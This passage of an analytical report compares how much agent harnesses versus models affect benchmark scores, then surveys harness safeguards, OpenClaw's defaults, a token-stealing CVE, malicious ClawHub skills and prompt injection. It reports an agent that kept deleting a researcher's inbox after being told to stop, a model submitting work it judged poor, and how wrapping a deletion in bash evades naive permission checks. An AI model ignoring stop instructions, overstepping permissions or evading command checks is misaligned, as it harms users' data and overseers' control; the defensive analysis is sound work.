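The model effect is how far a model's average score across all harnesses lies above or below the overall average. The harness effect is the same measure for a harness, averaged across all models. The interaction is the part of a model-harness pair's average score that these two effects don't explain, and it shows whether a harness suits some models better than others. Noise is the difference between a single run's score and the average for its pair. If every model runs equally often in every harness, the squares of these four parts, summed over all runs, equal the total variation in scores, so researchers can report each part as a percentage of that total.

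CORE-Bench offers a real example. It tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of a published scientific paper from its code and data. The team that runs its leaderboard had built a harness for it, CORE-Agent, and the researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran several models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, gives percentages, which for two of the models work out at these numbers of tasks solved out of 45:

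| | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 23 | 19 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 | 35 | 27 |
| Average | 21 | 27 | 24 |

The overall average is 24 tasks solved. Opus 4.5 averages 27 and Opus 4.1 averages 21, so the model effect is 3 tasks up or down. The harness effect is also 3. If the two effects simply added, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code would solve 24 + 3 + 3 = 30 tasks. It solved 35, so the interaction is 5. In a two-by-two table, the interaction is the same size in all four cells, though it can be up or down. The squares of the three effects are 9, 9 and 25, which add up to 43, so the model accounts for 21% of the variation, the harness for 21% and the interaction for 58%.

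The interaction between model and harness is large, so how much Claude Code adds depends on the model. Opus 4.5 solved 16 more tasks in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent, while Opus 4.1 solved 4 fewer. But the leaderboard has only one run for each pairing of model and harness, so the 58% figure includes noise and could change with a second run.

In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models in five published harnesses, three times each, on 107 medical tasks, which was enough to separate out the noise. On average over four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variation, the harness for 12%, the interaction between them for 12% and noise for 18%. The harness mattered most on questions about long patient histories, where it and the interaction together accounted for 40%.

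### Studies that found little difference

METR, a research group that tests what frontier models can do, has two general-purpose harnesses of its own. ReAct is a simple loop. Triframe is more elaborate. Before each step, one subagent gives advice, several propose actions and several more rate the proposals. Sceptics had suggested that METR was underrating models by not using the companies' own coding agents. In February 2026, METR compared Claude Code with ReAct, both running Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's Codex with Triframe, both running GPT-5.

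METR compared the harnesses by the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model can complete about half the time. To check whether the differences could be due to chance, METR used a bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the results and repeats the comparison on each. Claude Code beat the simple loop in 50.7% of the samples, an almost even split. Codex beat METR's own harness, Triframe, in 14.5%, which leans towards Triframe but was not a statistically significant difference.

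METR then checked whether Claude Code had run short of tokens. Raising the limit from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the preliminary estimate. A more serious limitation is that companies design these products for a person who checks in occasionally, whereas METR's tasks run unattended. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, even though no user was present. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once worked through a four-step plan, recognised at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. Both models date from 2025, so the result may not apply to current ones.

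More recently, Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models on all 642 programming tasks in the repaired set, SWE-Bench Pro V2. They tested each model in mini-SWE-agent and in Pi and OpenCode, two open-source harnesses with special tools for reading, searching and editing. Depending on the harness, GLM-5.3 solved 95.6% to 96.6% of the tasks and Kimi K3 solved 96.0% to 97.7%. The weakest model, Inkling, solved 91.6% in OpenCode and 84.1% in Pi, so it failed nearly twice as many tasks in Pi. Two of the three models solved more tasks in mini-SWE-agent than in Pi.

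In Dan and colleagues' analysis, the harness explains 0.3% of the variance and the model 2.7%. Both figures are tiny because the analysis treats every pass or fail as a separate result, so differences in task difficulty explain 32% of the variance and variation between individual attempts another 65%. If we leave those two out, the model accounts for about 80% of the rest, the harness for 9% and the interaction between them for 11%. Leaving the noise out of Wang and colleagues' figures gives roughly 71% for the model, 15% for the harness and 15% for the interaction. So the harness matters less on the programming tasks than on the medical ones, but the two studies are much closer than they look from the 0.3% figure. Two of the three models in the programming study also scored near the maximum, so no harness could add much to them.

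The harness had a larger effect on cost. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent and 1.3 million in Pi, while GLM-5.3 used about the same amount in all three harnesses. In the single-task comparison described earlier, the small harnesses cost less, so harness size alone is a poor predictor of an agent's running cost.

The broadest comparison is by Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*. They tested eight models on 54 benchmarks with 6,627 tasks in all. Each model ran in its maker's own harness and in Terminus-2, a research harness that works with any model. After they adjusted for benchmark difficulty, the gap between the best and worst models was 45 percentage points, 5.2 times the gap of about 9 points between the best and worst harnesses. But a wide gap between models was to be expected, because they ranged from the small, cheap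 GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6. Each company's harness also ran only that company's models, which makes it harder to separate the harness's effect from the model's.

Users choosing between published frameworks may care more about how those frameworks compare with each other. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) ran six models in both OpenClaw and a rival, Hermes Agent. Hermes had a higher task completion rate with every model, by an average of 2.4 percentage points in the first trial and 5.6 in the second. In the second trial, it also cost 1.71 times as much as OpenClaw.

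### Studies that found a large difference

The best-known jump was on CORE-Bench, where Opus 4.5 solved 42% of the tasks in CORE-Agent and 78% in Claude Code. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the leaderboard team's announcement, Carlini had also found grading errors. The team checked the answers by hand, accepted eight that the grader had rejected, and dropped one task that had become impossible because its data had gone offline. This raised the Claude Code score to 95%. The 42% score predates that check, so comparing it with 95% would count the grading corrections as part of the harness's effect. The fairer comparison is between 42% and 78%, which is still a very big difference for one model.

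Ding, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *WildClawBench*, used 60 longer and more varied tasks, such as scheduling meetings from emailed instructions or turning a football match into a report with video clips. They ran four models in four harnesses and scored the results in percent:

| Model | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Codex | Hermes Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.3 | 48.4 | 56.8 | 50.7 |
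| GLM 5 | 42.6 | 31.0 | 38.9 | 46.4 |
| MiMo V2 Pro | 40.2 | 29.9 | 35.3 | 48.1 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 33.8 | 32.0 | 35.8 | 37.1 |

Across harnesses, GPT-5.4's scores range over 8 points and MiMo V2 Pro's over 18. By the same calculation as in the CORE-Bench example, the model still accounts for most of the variation, about 64%, while the harness accounts for 22% and interaction and noise together for 15%.

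Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim for the harness in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. They argue that on long tasks, when the models are about equally capable, the harness often affects the score more than the model does. Part of their evidence is a set of published score gaps between harnesses running the same model. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. On a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 scored 46% in a harness made for programming and 12% in a general-purpose one. Most of the published figures come from public leaderboards, where teams with different budgets built the harnesses and many things differed at once.

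They therefore ran their own experiment, with three models and three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The first harness was deliberately bare, with no compaction, retries or checks. The second had compaction, simpler tools and retries. The third also had the model check its work at each step, detected repeated actions, and could return to an earlier state. The average score was 53% with the first harness, 58% with the second and 63% with the third. Changing the harness changed each model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while the models' scores in any one harness were never more than 5 points apart. The variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models, though Zhang, Xu and colleagues do not expect this ratio to hold everywhere.

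### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement is about which models the researchers chose. A percentage of variance, or a ratio like 5.2 or 7.8, depends on how different the models are as well as on what the harness does. The gaps in percentage points, averaged over the other factor, make this easier to see:

| Comparison | Best to worst model | Best to worst harness |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 45 | 9 |
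| Ding and colleagues | 17 | 10 |
| CORE-Bench, two models | 13 | 13 |
| Dan and colleagues | 9 | 3 |
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | 2 | 10 |

The harness gap is between 9 and 13 points in every case except the programming tasks that the models had nearly mastered. The model gap ranges from 2 to 45 points. Zhang, Xu and colleagues picked three models close together on a coding leaderboard, while Shi and colleagues picked eight of very different strength, so both could be right about the same harnesses. The gap in points is the more useful figure for someone deciding whether to leave a framework, because they can usually keep the same model.

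Many of the large gaps between harnesses, however, have a poor harness on one side, so a 10-point gap between the best and worst doesn't mean that a mature harness beats a competent small one by 10 points. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines why GPT-5.4 solved only 51% of the tasks on a corrected version of CORE-Bench in CORE-Agent, compared with 95% in Codex. When a paper's code failed to run, agents in Codex mostly repaired the fault, while agents in CORE-Agent were much more likely to abandon the code and write a replacement. Across all the harnesses, repairs led to a correct answer 95% of the time, compared with 68% for rewrites.

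Poor harnesses also lose points by failing to deliver an answer. On two of Wang and colleagues' four sets of tasks, the share of runs that ended with any answer differed between harnesses by up to 54 percentage points. On questions where every harness produced an answer, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. METR's harnesses and the three that Dan and colleagues used were all competent, and the gaps between them were mostly small.

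The experiment by Zhang, Xu and colleagues is the main evidence that gains continue beyond that point. Their second harness was already reasonable, and the additions in the third raised GLM-5.1 by another 9 points and GPT-5.4 by 5, but Kimi K2.6 by only 1.5. The experiment used two runs on 100 tasks, so the 1.5-point gain could easily be chance, though the 9-point gain probably isn't.

Another explanation is that companies train their models to work in their own harnesses. The CORE-Bench team suggested this for Opus 4.5 and Claude Code, and it would fit Ding and colleagues' finding that GPT-5.4 did best in Codex, also made by OpenAI. Other results suggest that this isn't a general rule. METR found no advantage in pairing Anthropic's or OpenAI's models with the company's own harness. On the corrected CORE-Bench, Opus 4.6 solved every task in CORE-Agent and 92% in Claude Code. GPT-5.4 scored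 85% in OpenCode, which OpenAI did not make, so its very low score in CORE-Agent seems to be due more to CORE-Agent than to any special fit with Codex. The CORE-Bench team also guessed that detailed instructions written for weaker models hinder stronger ones, but Opus 4.6's perfect score in CORE-Agent makes that doubtful too.

Grading errors can also exaggerate a gap between harnesses. Nadgir and colleagues found mistakes in 15 of the original CORE-Bench tasks and shortcuts to the answer in 20. On their corrected set of 39 tasks, Opus 4.5 solved 35 in Claude Code and 32 in CORE-Agent, a gap of 8 percentage points, down from 36. Grading may not explain all of the change, because they also replaced some tasks, and the model used extended reasoning only in Claude Code.

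The original jump also looks unusual beside the rest of that leaderboard. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimates how well different harnesses agree on the ranking of models, where 1 is perfect agreement. CORE-Bench scored 0.85, the highest of the nine benchmarks compared this way. Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, scored 0.15, though with a very wide margin of error. When the researchers pooled all nine, they could not tell whether models or harnesses varied more.

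Two harnesses with the same average score can also succeed on different tasks. Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 corrected CORE-Bench tasks in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the results differed on 12 tasks. A company that switched harnesses might see no change in its success rate and still find that some jobs it relied on had stopped working, which is a reason to stay with a familiar framework.

Time limits explain part of the gaps in Ding and colleagues' table. Claude Code was slow in their set-up, and more of its runs timed out before producing anything that could be graded. Doubling the time limit raised GPT-5.4's score in OpenClaw from 50.3% to 56.5%, almost exactly its score in Codex with the normal limit. A user who can wait may therefore get much of the benefit of a better harness.

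How much the harness matters also depends on how much of the job it does itself. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an agent must collect trade records from an unreliable online service. The standard harness repeated failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Two leading models each scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The grader also rewarded well-formed reports even when the records were invented. When the models had to make these decisions themselves and the grader checked the actual records, eight models scored from 0 to 0.97 on a scale of 0 to 1. A harness can do nearly all of a narrow, predictable job like this, but somebody has to write it for that job.

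### Whether the gains are easy to copy

Suppose a mature harness adds ten points for some user. A rule on that framework would make the user choose between compliance and those ten points only if the same engineering weren't available elsewhere, and it often is. Codex and OpenCode are open source, so anyone can read or fork their code. Claude Code is proprietary, but people can still imitate its general ideas. Compaction, for example, needs little more than one extra model call to request a summary.

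Wang and colleagues' small harness gives some idea of how well a team can do by imitating mature harnesses. They built it on LangGraph with compaction, a to-do list and directly listed tools, to study those mechanisms rather than to compete with products. With Qwen3.6, it completed 44% of the website tasks and answered 88% of the questions about patient histories, while the best of the five published harnesses scored 47% and 86%. With GPT-OSS-120B, it scored 18% and 72%, while Claude Code scored 26% and 80%. None of the other four published harnesses exceeded 3% on the website tasks with that model. The comparison is only rough because the input limits differed. Still, a research team using a few well-chosen mechanisms came close to the best products and clearly beat some of them.

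A single setting can matter as much as a whole mechanism. When Wang and colleagues turned off the tool search in Hermes Agent, Qwen3.6's success rate on twelve of the website tasks rose from 17% to 50%. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report that when the software company Vercel cut the number of tools in one of its agents from 15 to two, the agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100%. Changes like these take minutes to copy but much longer to find, because somebody has to run the agent many times and work out why it fails.

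Automatic harness optimisation uses a program to do that search. The program runs an agent on a set of tasks and passes the record of its failures to a model, which proposes changes to the harness. The program then tests the new version, keeps it if the score improves, and repeats. The agent's own model stays the same. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite a method called AHE, which raised GPT-5.4's score from 69.7% to 77.0% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Another method, Meta-Harness, reached 76.4% on the same benchmark. Engineers at LangChain had earlier raised a model's score there from 52.8% to 66.5% by improving the prompt, the checks and other parts of the harness by hand. These results show that a fair amount of performance engineering no longer needs an experienced team, though they don't show whether the programs or the engineers do better, because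 the starting points differ.

It does need a large set of tasks that a computer can mark, and money to run them repeatedly. A benchmark provides the tasks, but the shop's developer would have to write her own if her work differed from the benchmark's tasks. A harness optimised on one benchmark may also fit that benchmark's quirks, such as its answer format, and improve less on real work. Evidence on whether the gains carry over to other models is mixed. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report that AHE's improvements transferred between model families, but that the harness LangChain had tuned around one model scored lower with another.

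Performance therefore gives people only a weak reason to stay with a framework they would otherwise leave. It is weakest for programming with a strong model, where a small public harness does about as well as the large ones. It is stronger for long tasks on websites with a weaker open-weight model, where most published harnesses did badly and a home-made one could easily do worse.

Optimisation may also affect the parts of a harness that a regulator would care about. If the score counts only finished tasks, the search will tend to remove confirmation prompts, because they stall unattended test runs. The prompts will remain only if whoever sets up the search protects them from changes or makes the score depend on them.

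## Safeguards, defaults and distribution in published frameworks

Much of a framework's performance is easy to copy, but its maintainers also decide which commands an agent may run without asking, which files and passwords it can reach, and what record it leaves. They choose the default settings and, largely, where users get the software and its plug-ins.

### One risky command, step by step

Suppose the shop's developer is again repairing her discount test, and the model wrongly concludes that some old data is causing the failure. It outputs this tool call:

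`bash -c "rm -rf ~/shop-data"`

`bash -c` starts a second shell to run the command in quotation marks, which deletes a folder and everything in it. The folder contains last year's orders.

A harness with a full set of safeguards would begin with a permission check. OpenClaw's documentation page *Exec approvals* describes a general policy and an allowlist, a list of commands the user has accepted in advance. A sandboxed agent's command runs on the real machine only if the policy and the allowlist both permit it and, where the settings require approval, the user agrees. Such checks are easy to get wrong. If a deletion is wrapped in a `bash` command, a check that reads only the start of the command finds `bash`, which most developers would allow, and misses the deletion. In a May 2026 security roadmap, OpenClaw reports that its check now also reads the commands inside common wrappers such as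 `bash`.

OpenClaw's approval prompt then highlights the programs inside the wrapper, so the developer can see `rm` before she agrees, if she reads the prompt. Claude Code now replaces most prompts with a classifier that, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, examines each tool call and tries to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

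If she approves the deletion, a sandbox can still save the orders. Inside a container that holds only the project's code, the folder doesn't exist, so the command deletes nothing. OpenClaw also has a library called fs-safe, which stops a plug-in's file-handling code from writing outside its own folder. As the roadmap points out, fs-safe is much weaker than a sandbox because a plug-in that can run shell commands can bypass it.

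A sandbox on a laptop does not protect a shop's live database that the agent reaches over the network. What the agent can do there depends on the permissions of its database account. If the account is read-only, a request to delete customer records fails. The harness can also limit where the agent connects. NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026) describes NemoClaw, a layer around OpenClaw that intercepts any connection to an unlisted address and lets the operator decide whether to allow it.

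Finally, the harness can log the model's replies, the tool calls and the results in order, so that the developer can later find out why the model tried to delete the folder.

The nineteen-line loop has almost none of this. The shell runs under the developer's own account and inherits any credentials stored in her environment, usually including the key used to pay for the model. The log exists only in memory, so it disappears when the program ends. The step and time limits don't prevent the deletion, which takes one step and probably less than a second.

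### What a framework decides, layer by layer

Liu's report for the United Nations University divides an agent into eight layers, from the model up to the screen or channel through which people reach it. Liu offers the layers as a way of analysing agents, not as a technical standard. Liu does not rank them by difficulty, so the last column below is a rough judgement.

| Layer | What it settles | In the nineteen-line loop | What it takes to do better |
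|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Model | Which model proposes actions | One named model | Changing the name |
| 2. Provider access | Switching between model companies, limits on use | One company's library | A free library such as LiteLLM |
| 3. Context | What the model reads at each step | The rules and the whole log | Little to shorten the log, a lot to stop the model obeying instructions hidden in a web page |
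| 4. Tools | Which programs, plug-ins and credentials the agent can use | The whole shell and the user's credentials | Little to remove a tool, constant work to check other people's plug-ins |
| 5. Governance | When a proposed action may go ahead | No check | Two lines for a prompt, far more for a check that understands commands |
| 6. Orchestration | The order of steps, subagents, when to stop | A limit of 20 steps | A few lines, more with subagents |
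| 7. Session | What survives an interruption | Nothing | A line or two to save the log, far more to resume safely |
| 8. Entry points | How people start, watch and stop the agent | A terminal window | Little on one machine, a lot for safe remote access |

Several safeguards, such as the step limit, the saved log, the confirmation prompt and the read-only password, are so easy to add that leaving them out is a choice. Every harness Liu reviewed limits the number of steps, probably because an endless loop costs its owner money. A missing confirmation prompt, by contrast, does the owner no harm until something goes wrong.

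A working stop button is also easy to build. Liu describes an OpenClaw agent that kept deleting a security researcher's inbox after the researcher told it to stop. The model may not act on an instruction typed into the chat, but a button that makes the harness end the loop works whatever the model outputs.

The hardest safeguard in the inventory is protection against prompt injection, in which a web page, an email or a plug-in contains instructions that the model follows as if they came from the user. Liu concludes that no single measure is enough and recommends combining several, such as refusing sensitive actions after the agent has read untrusted text. Resuming safely after an interruption is also difficult. If an agent crashes just after refunding a customer, a simple restart may send the refund again. To prevent this, the tool has to recognise the repeated request, and somebody has to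 set that up separately for each outside service.

A subagent can end up with wider access than the agent that started it, for example when the subagent calls an outside tool that has its own, more powerful credentials. To prevent this, developers have to specify what each subagent may use instead of letting it inherit access automatically.

Liu estimates that building a competent harness costs about as much as running the model, but gives no figures. Maintaining a harness may matter more than building the first version. OpenClaw's maintainers use 148 search rules, each based on a past flaw, report or review, to find the same mistakes in new code. A newcomer can copy the existing rules but will not have the people who write new ones.

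The harnesses Liu compared have converged on many features. They differ most in things a user can't see, such as how many permission checks each tool call passes through, whether anyone can read the summaries that replace old parts of the log, and whether saved logs survive an upgrade. The shop could use two agents for a month without learning which had better safeguards.

### Why a default matters when the code is easy to copy

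A new default applies to every later installation unless the user changes it. Most people who install a framework want an assistant, not a programming project, so many probably keep the default settings, though it is hard to establish how many.

OpenClaw runs on its users' own machines. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)*, a third-party check of OpenClaw's code, found no telemetry (automatic reporting of how people use the program). Without it, the maintainers could not have counted how many users changed a setting.

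Some indirect evidence suggests that people change defaults that annoy them. OpenClaw's roadmap describes prompts arriving faster than anyone can read them, until users switch on "YOLO mode", which runs commands without asking. Claude Code used to ask before every file change and shell command, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that some developers turned these checks off with a setting whose name begins with "dangerously". Neither company says what share of users did so. A sandbox or a restricted network connection interrupts people less often, so users will probably leave it on longer.

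The makers have also changed these defaults. In February 2026, according to the third-party check, OpenClaw asked for approval before running commands. An April copy of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes running without approval as "now the default host behavior", and the May version has the same default. Kilo, a company that hosts OpenClaw for customers, says in its own *Exec Approvals* that the default is to refuse every command until the customer lists the permitted ones.

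| Product | What happens by default when the agent wants to run a command |
|---|---|
| OpenClaw, February 2026 | It asks the user |
| OpenClaw, April and May 2026 | It runs the command |
| OpenClaw hosted by Kilo | It refuses unless the customer has listed the command |
| Claude Code, before auto mode | It asks the user |
| Claude Code on Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, since August 2026 | A classifier decides |

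In both periods, OpenClaw could be set to ask the user for approval or not, and only the default settings changed. Someone who installed it in April therefore got less protection than someone who installed it in February, and probably neither knew. The February entry relies on one outside analysis, but the word "now" in the April documentation supports it.

OpenClaw later added its own automatic reviewer, but users have to opt in. The announcement, *Safer Than YOLO*, said, "We are not changing the default today." By July, OpenClaw's *Permission modes* recommended the reviewer for coding agents and gave the command to turn it on. That helps people who read the documentation, but they are also the most likely to have thought about permissions already.

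Even the maintainers' arguments depend on what counts as the default. In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and found serious failures. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, objects on its blog that the researchers disabled the guardrails, gave the agents administrator rights and used no sandbox, then presented this setup as what users get when they install OpenClaw. He may be right about the defaults in February and about the administrator rights. But by April the approval prompts were off by default, and so was the sandbox, according to guidance from Singapore's IMDA.

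### How OpenClaw spread

Steinberger started OpenClaw as an experiment on his Mac in Vienna. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* dates the public launch to November 2025. He first called it Clawdbot, renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026 after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and renamed it OpenClaw by the end of that week.

Censys, a company that scans the internet, reports in *OpenClaw in the Wild* that the number of OpenClaw copies reachable from the public internet grew from about 1,000 to 21,639 in less than a week. Censys could see only these exposed copies, so its figure is not the number of users.

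An ordinary OpenClaw installation accepts connections only from the same machine, and the documentation recommended an encrypted tunnel for access from elsewhere. Some people will have exposed their copies by changing the setting. Others will have installed OpenClaw with Docker, and the third-party check found that the supplied Docker file opened the program to the network. SecurityScorecard, a security-rating company, wrote that OpenClaw was open to the network "out of the box", which was true of the Docker file but not of the ordinary installation. The scans don't show how many exposed copies came from each type of installation.

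Most of the exposed copies Censys found still required a token, a long password, before anyone could use them. Recent versions also would not start on an open network without a token or password, and most of the exposed copies seem to have kept this default.

The published counts come from two scanning operations, one by SecurityScorecard's STRIKE team and one by Censys. The STRIKE team identified OpenClaw by signs such as its icons and security certificates, and the team's total rose as it kept scanning. The March figure below comes from the blog post *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026), for which CyberDesserts ran a new query on Censys's data.

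| Date in 2026 | Who scanned | Exposed copies |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 |
| 9 February | SecurityScorecard | 40,214, at 28,663 internet addresses |
| Later in February | SecurityScorecard | about 135,000 |
| 31 March | Censys data, queried by CyberDesserts | 63,070 |

CyberDesserts concludes that exposure fell by about 53% after February, but it compares one company's scan with another's. Censys's own figures nearly tripled between January and March, although its two queries differed because the January one searched for the older product names. Exposure may well have peaked and fallen, but these figures aren't comparable enough to measure by how much.

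The share of vulnerable copies varies in the same way. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* puts it at 35.4%. HEAL Security's *15,200 OpenClaw Control Panels with Full System Access Exposed to the Internet* repeats STRIKE's count of 15,200 vulnerable copies and 42,900 addresses, which gives the same percentage. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives 63%, possibly because it defines "vulnerable" more broadly. All of these are estimates of how many copies attackers could have taken over, not how many they actually did.

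### The flaw that one click could trigger

In late January, researchers at the security company DepthFirst found a flaw that the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities now lists as CVE-2026-25253. The Hacker News (2026) gives the flaw's severity as 8.8 out of 10.

OpenClaw's control page opens in a browser and connects to the gateway, the part of the program that runs the agent. The page took the gateway's address from the link that opened it, so an attacker could put the address of their own server in a link and persuade a user to click it. The page would then send the user's token to the attacker's server. With that token, the attacker could connect to the real gateway, switch off the sandbox and the permission checks, and run any command.

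GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) adds that the attack worked even when the gateway accepted only local connections, because the victim's own browser made the connection. The safe network default therefore did not stop the attack, and a successful attacker could remove most of the other safeguards. MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which records that the attack had been demonstrated and could give total control, but that attackers could not automate it.

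The maintainers released a fix on 30 January, in version 2026.1.29. SonicWall, another security company, examined the fix and found that the page now asked for confirmation whenever the gateway address changed. Everyone who installed OpenClaw after the release got the fix, but earlier users had to update. When SecurityScorecard published its scan ten days after the release, 78% of the exposed copies still carried the names Clawdbot or Moltbot, so most were probably running old code. But people who leave a program open to the internet may be less likely than other users to update it, so the figure may not apply to all users.

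More reports followed, and Steinberger counts 1,309 on GitHub between 10 January and 30 April. The maintainers published 535 of them as security advisories and closed 746 as invalid. Of the 109 reports marked critical, they closed 95. They were judging complaints about their own software, so outsiders may disagree with some of these decisions, but many of the reports seem to have been poor. For example, Steinberger says people reported that plug-ins can execute code, which plug-ins are designed to do.

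### The malicious plug-ins on ClawHub

ClawHub, the public store for OpenClaw's skills, accepted uploads from anyone whose GitHub account was at least a week old. Antiy CERT, the incident team of a Chinese antivirus company, reports in *ClawHavoc* that the first malicious skill appeared on 27 January and that seven attackers added 386 more on 31 January.

The security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then in the store with the help of an OpenClaw agent, and a Koi researcher checked every finding. They found 341 malicious skills, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign. Most looked like useful tools, such as a video summariser or a cryptocurrency wallet tracker. Their instructions required the user to install another program first, which stole passwords, browser data and wallets.

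A sandbox around the agent would not have helped with these skills, because the victims installed the harmful program themselves. In two other skills, hundreds of lines of working code hid a command that gave an attacker control of the machine when the agent used the skill. A sandbox could have limited that damage. Only the store could have caught both methods with one check before anyone downloaded the skills.

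| Who counted | Date in 2026 | Malicious skills | Drawn from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 1 February | 341 | 2,857 skills in the store |
| Antiy CERT | 5 February | 1,184 | Everything found in the store's history |
| Koi | 16 February | 824 | A store of more than 10,700 skills |

Antiy CERT's total is larger partly because it includes skills that ClawHub had already removed. IMDA's figure of more than 800 probably comes from Koi's second count. Between Koi's two counts, the number of malicious skills more than doubled, but their share of the store fell from about 12% to about 8%. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, cites a higher estimate from Bitdefender Labs, about 17% of the skills Bitdefender analysed in the first few weeks. TechInformed reports that the security company Snyk found critical flaws that exposed passwords or keys in 283 of 3,984 skills. Snyk was counting dangerous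 mistakes, which an honest author can make, so its number should not be added to the others.

Two accounts had uploaded 1,067 of the 1,184 packages in Antiy CERT's count, or 90%. A basic limit on how many skills a new account could publish would have slowed the uploaders, though they could have opened more accounts. Sixty malicious packages were still available on 5 February, with 14,285 downloads between them. Some of those downloads may have come from researchers or automated programs, so the number of victims is unknown.

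ClawHub first let users report skills and hid any skill that more than three people had reported, though Antiy CERT gives the threshold as three or more. It then began sending every new skill to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. According to OpenClaw, a language model also reads each skill and summarises what its code does. ClawHub approves skills that look harmless, puts a warning on suspicious ones, blocks malicious ones and rescans the whole store daily. OpenClaw acknowledges in its announcement that a skill can still pass if it contains plain-language instructions for the agent to do something harmful. In June, OpenClaw worked with NVIDIA to add a scanner that looks for such hidden instructions and a card on each skill showing what it does and where it came from.

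Scanning also creates work for people. In one month the ClawHub team closed more than 700 moderation cases, and about 460 of them were appeals from authors whose skills the scanner had wrongly marked as suspicious. A two-person project could copy ClawHub's code, but it would struggle to handle that many appeals.

### From an experiment to OpenClaw Enterprise

By spring 2026, OpenClaw had an organisation behind it that a regulator could contact. Steinberger had previously made releases alone, but an employee of the OpenClaw Foundation now shared the work, and each release went through scripted checks and a sign-off. Tencent supplied full-time maintainers. OpenAI, where Steinberger ran a team, contributed computing and security tools.

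*OpenClaw Enterprise* (Lin, 2026) announced a version of OpenClaw for organisations on 29 September. This version started at OpenAI, which donated it to the Foundation, and Red Hat and NVIDIA helped develop it further. It adds firm boundaries between trusted and untrusted work, sandboxes, reviews by a language model and detailed permissions. When announced, it had not reached version 1.0 and was suitable for internal pilots, which Red Hat and OpenAI were running.

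Lin writes that most organisations' IT departments ban agents like OpenClaw by default, and that their main request was stronger security. Chinese authorities had also restricted its use in state offices in March. Evidently, customers can get safeguards built by refusing to install a product, without any law on frameworks. But OpenClaw Enterprise is a separate product, and people who install ordinary OpenClaw at home don't get its protections. Steinberger says the ordinary version is made for one trusted person per agent, and has accepted that home users will lose some features to protect companies that share it among many people.

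### Who runs the distribution channels

A framework and its plug-ins reach users through several channels, and each operator has different powers.

| Channel | Who runs it | What the operator can remove | What it can require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code host, such as GitHub | Microsoft, which owns GitHub | A project or an account | Proof of identity, stronger log-ins |
| Package registry, such as npm | GitHub | A package or one release of it | Stronger log-ins, a record of where the code came from |
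| Plug-in store, such as ClawHub | The OpenClaw project | A skill, or downloads of one version | Scans, checks on publishers, a description of what the skill does |
| Updates | The framework's maintainers, and administrators on company machines | An unsafe feature, from the next version on | New defaults and confirmation steps |
| Shared protocol, such as the Model Context Protocol | The Agentic AI Foundation | Nothing that people have already installed | Features that compatible software must have |

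Several of these channels depend on GitHub, which hosts OpenClaw's code and security reports, owns the registry from which many people install the program, and supplies the accounts people need to publish on ClawHub. The attackers also stored some of their harmful programs on GitHub, in password-protected files that automatic scanners couldn't open.

Package registries matter to agents even when the framework is sound. In March 2026, an attacker took over the account of a maintainer of axios, a package that programmers download about 100 million times a week. According to Liu, the attacker left the axios code unchanged but added a dependency, a second package that installs automatically with it. That package downloaded a program giving the attacker remote control. Wiz Research found axios in roughly 80% of cloud and coding environments, and saw the malicious code run in about 3% of those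 affected. Coding agents install packages frequently, often unsupervised, so they can install a malicious release within minutes. The registry could remove the release for everybody at once, which no framework maintainer could do.

How effective an update is depends on who controls the program. Anthropic made its classifier the default for four subscription plans in one announcement, and it lets enterprise account administrators choose for their own staff. OpenClaw's maintainers can change what the next version does, but users who run the program themselves decide when to update.

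The Model Context Protocol is a common format for connecting agents to outside tools. Since December 2025 it has belonged to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation set up with Anthropic, Block and OpenAI. The Agentic AI Foundation could, for example, require developers to declare whether each tool only reads data or can also change it. Harnesses would still have to act on the declaration, and a dishonest developer could make a false one.

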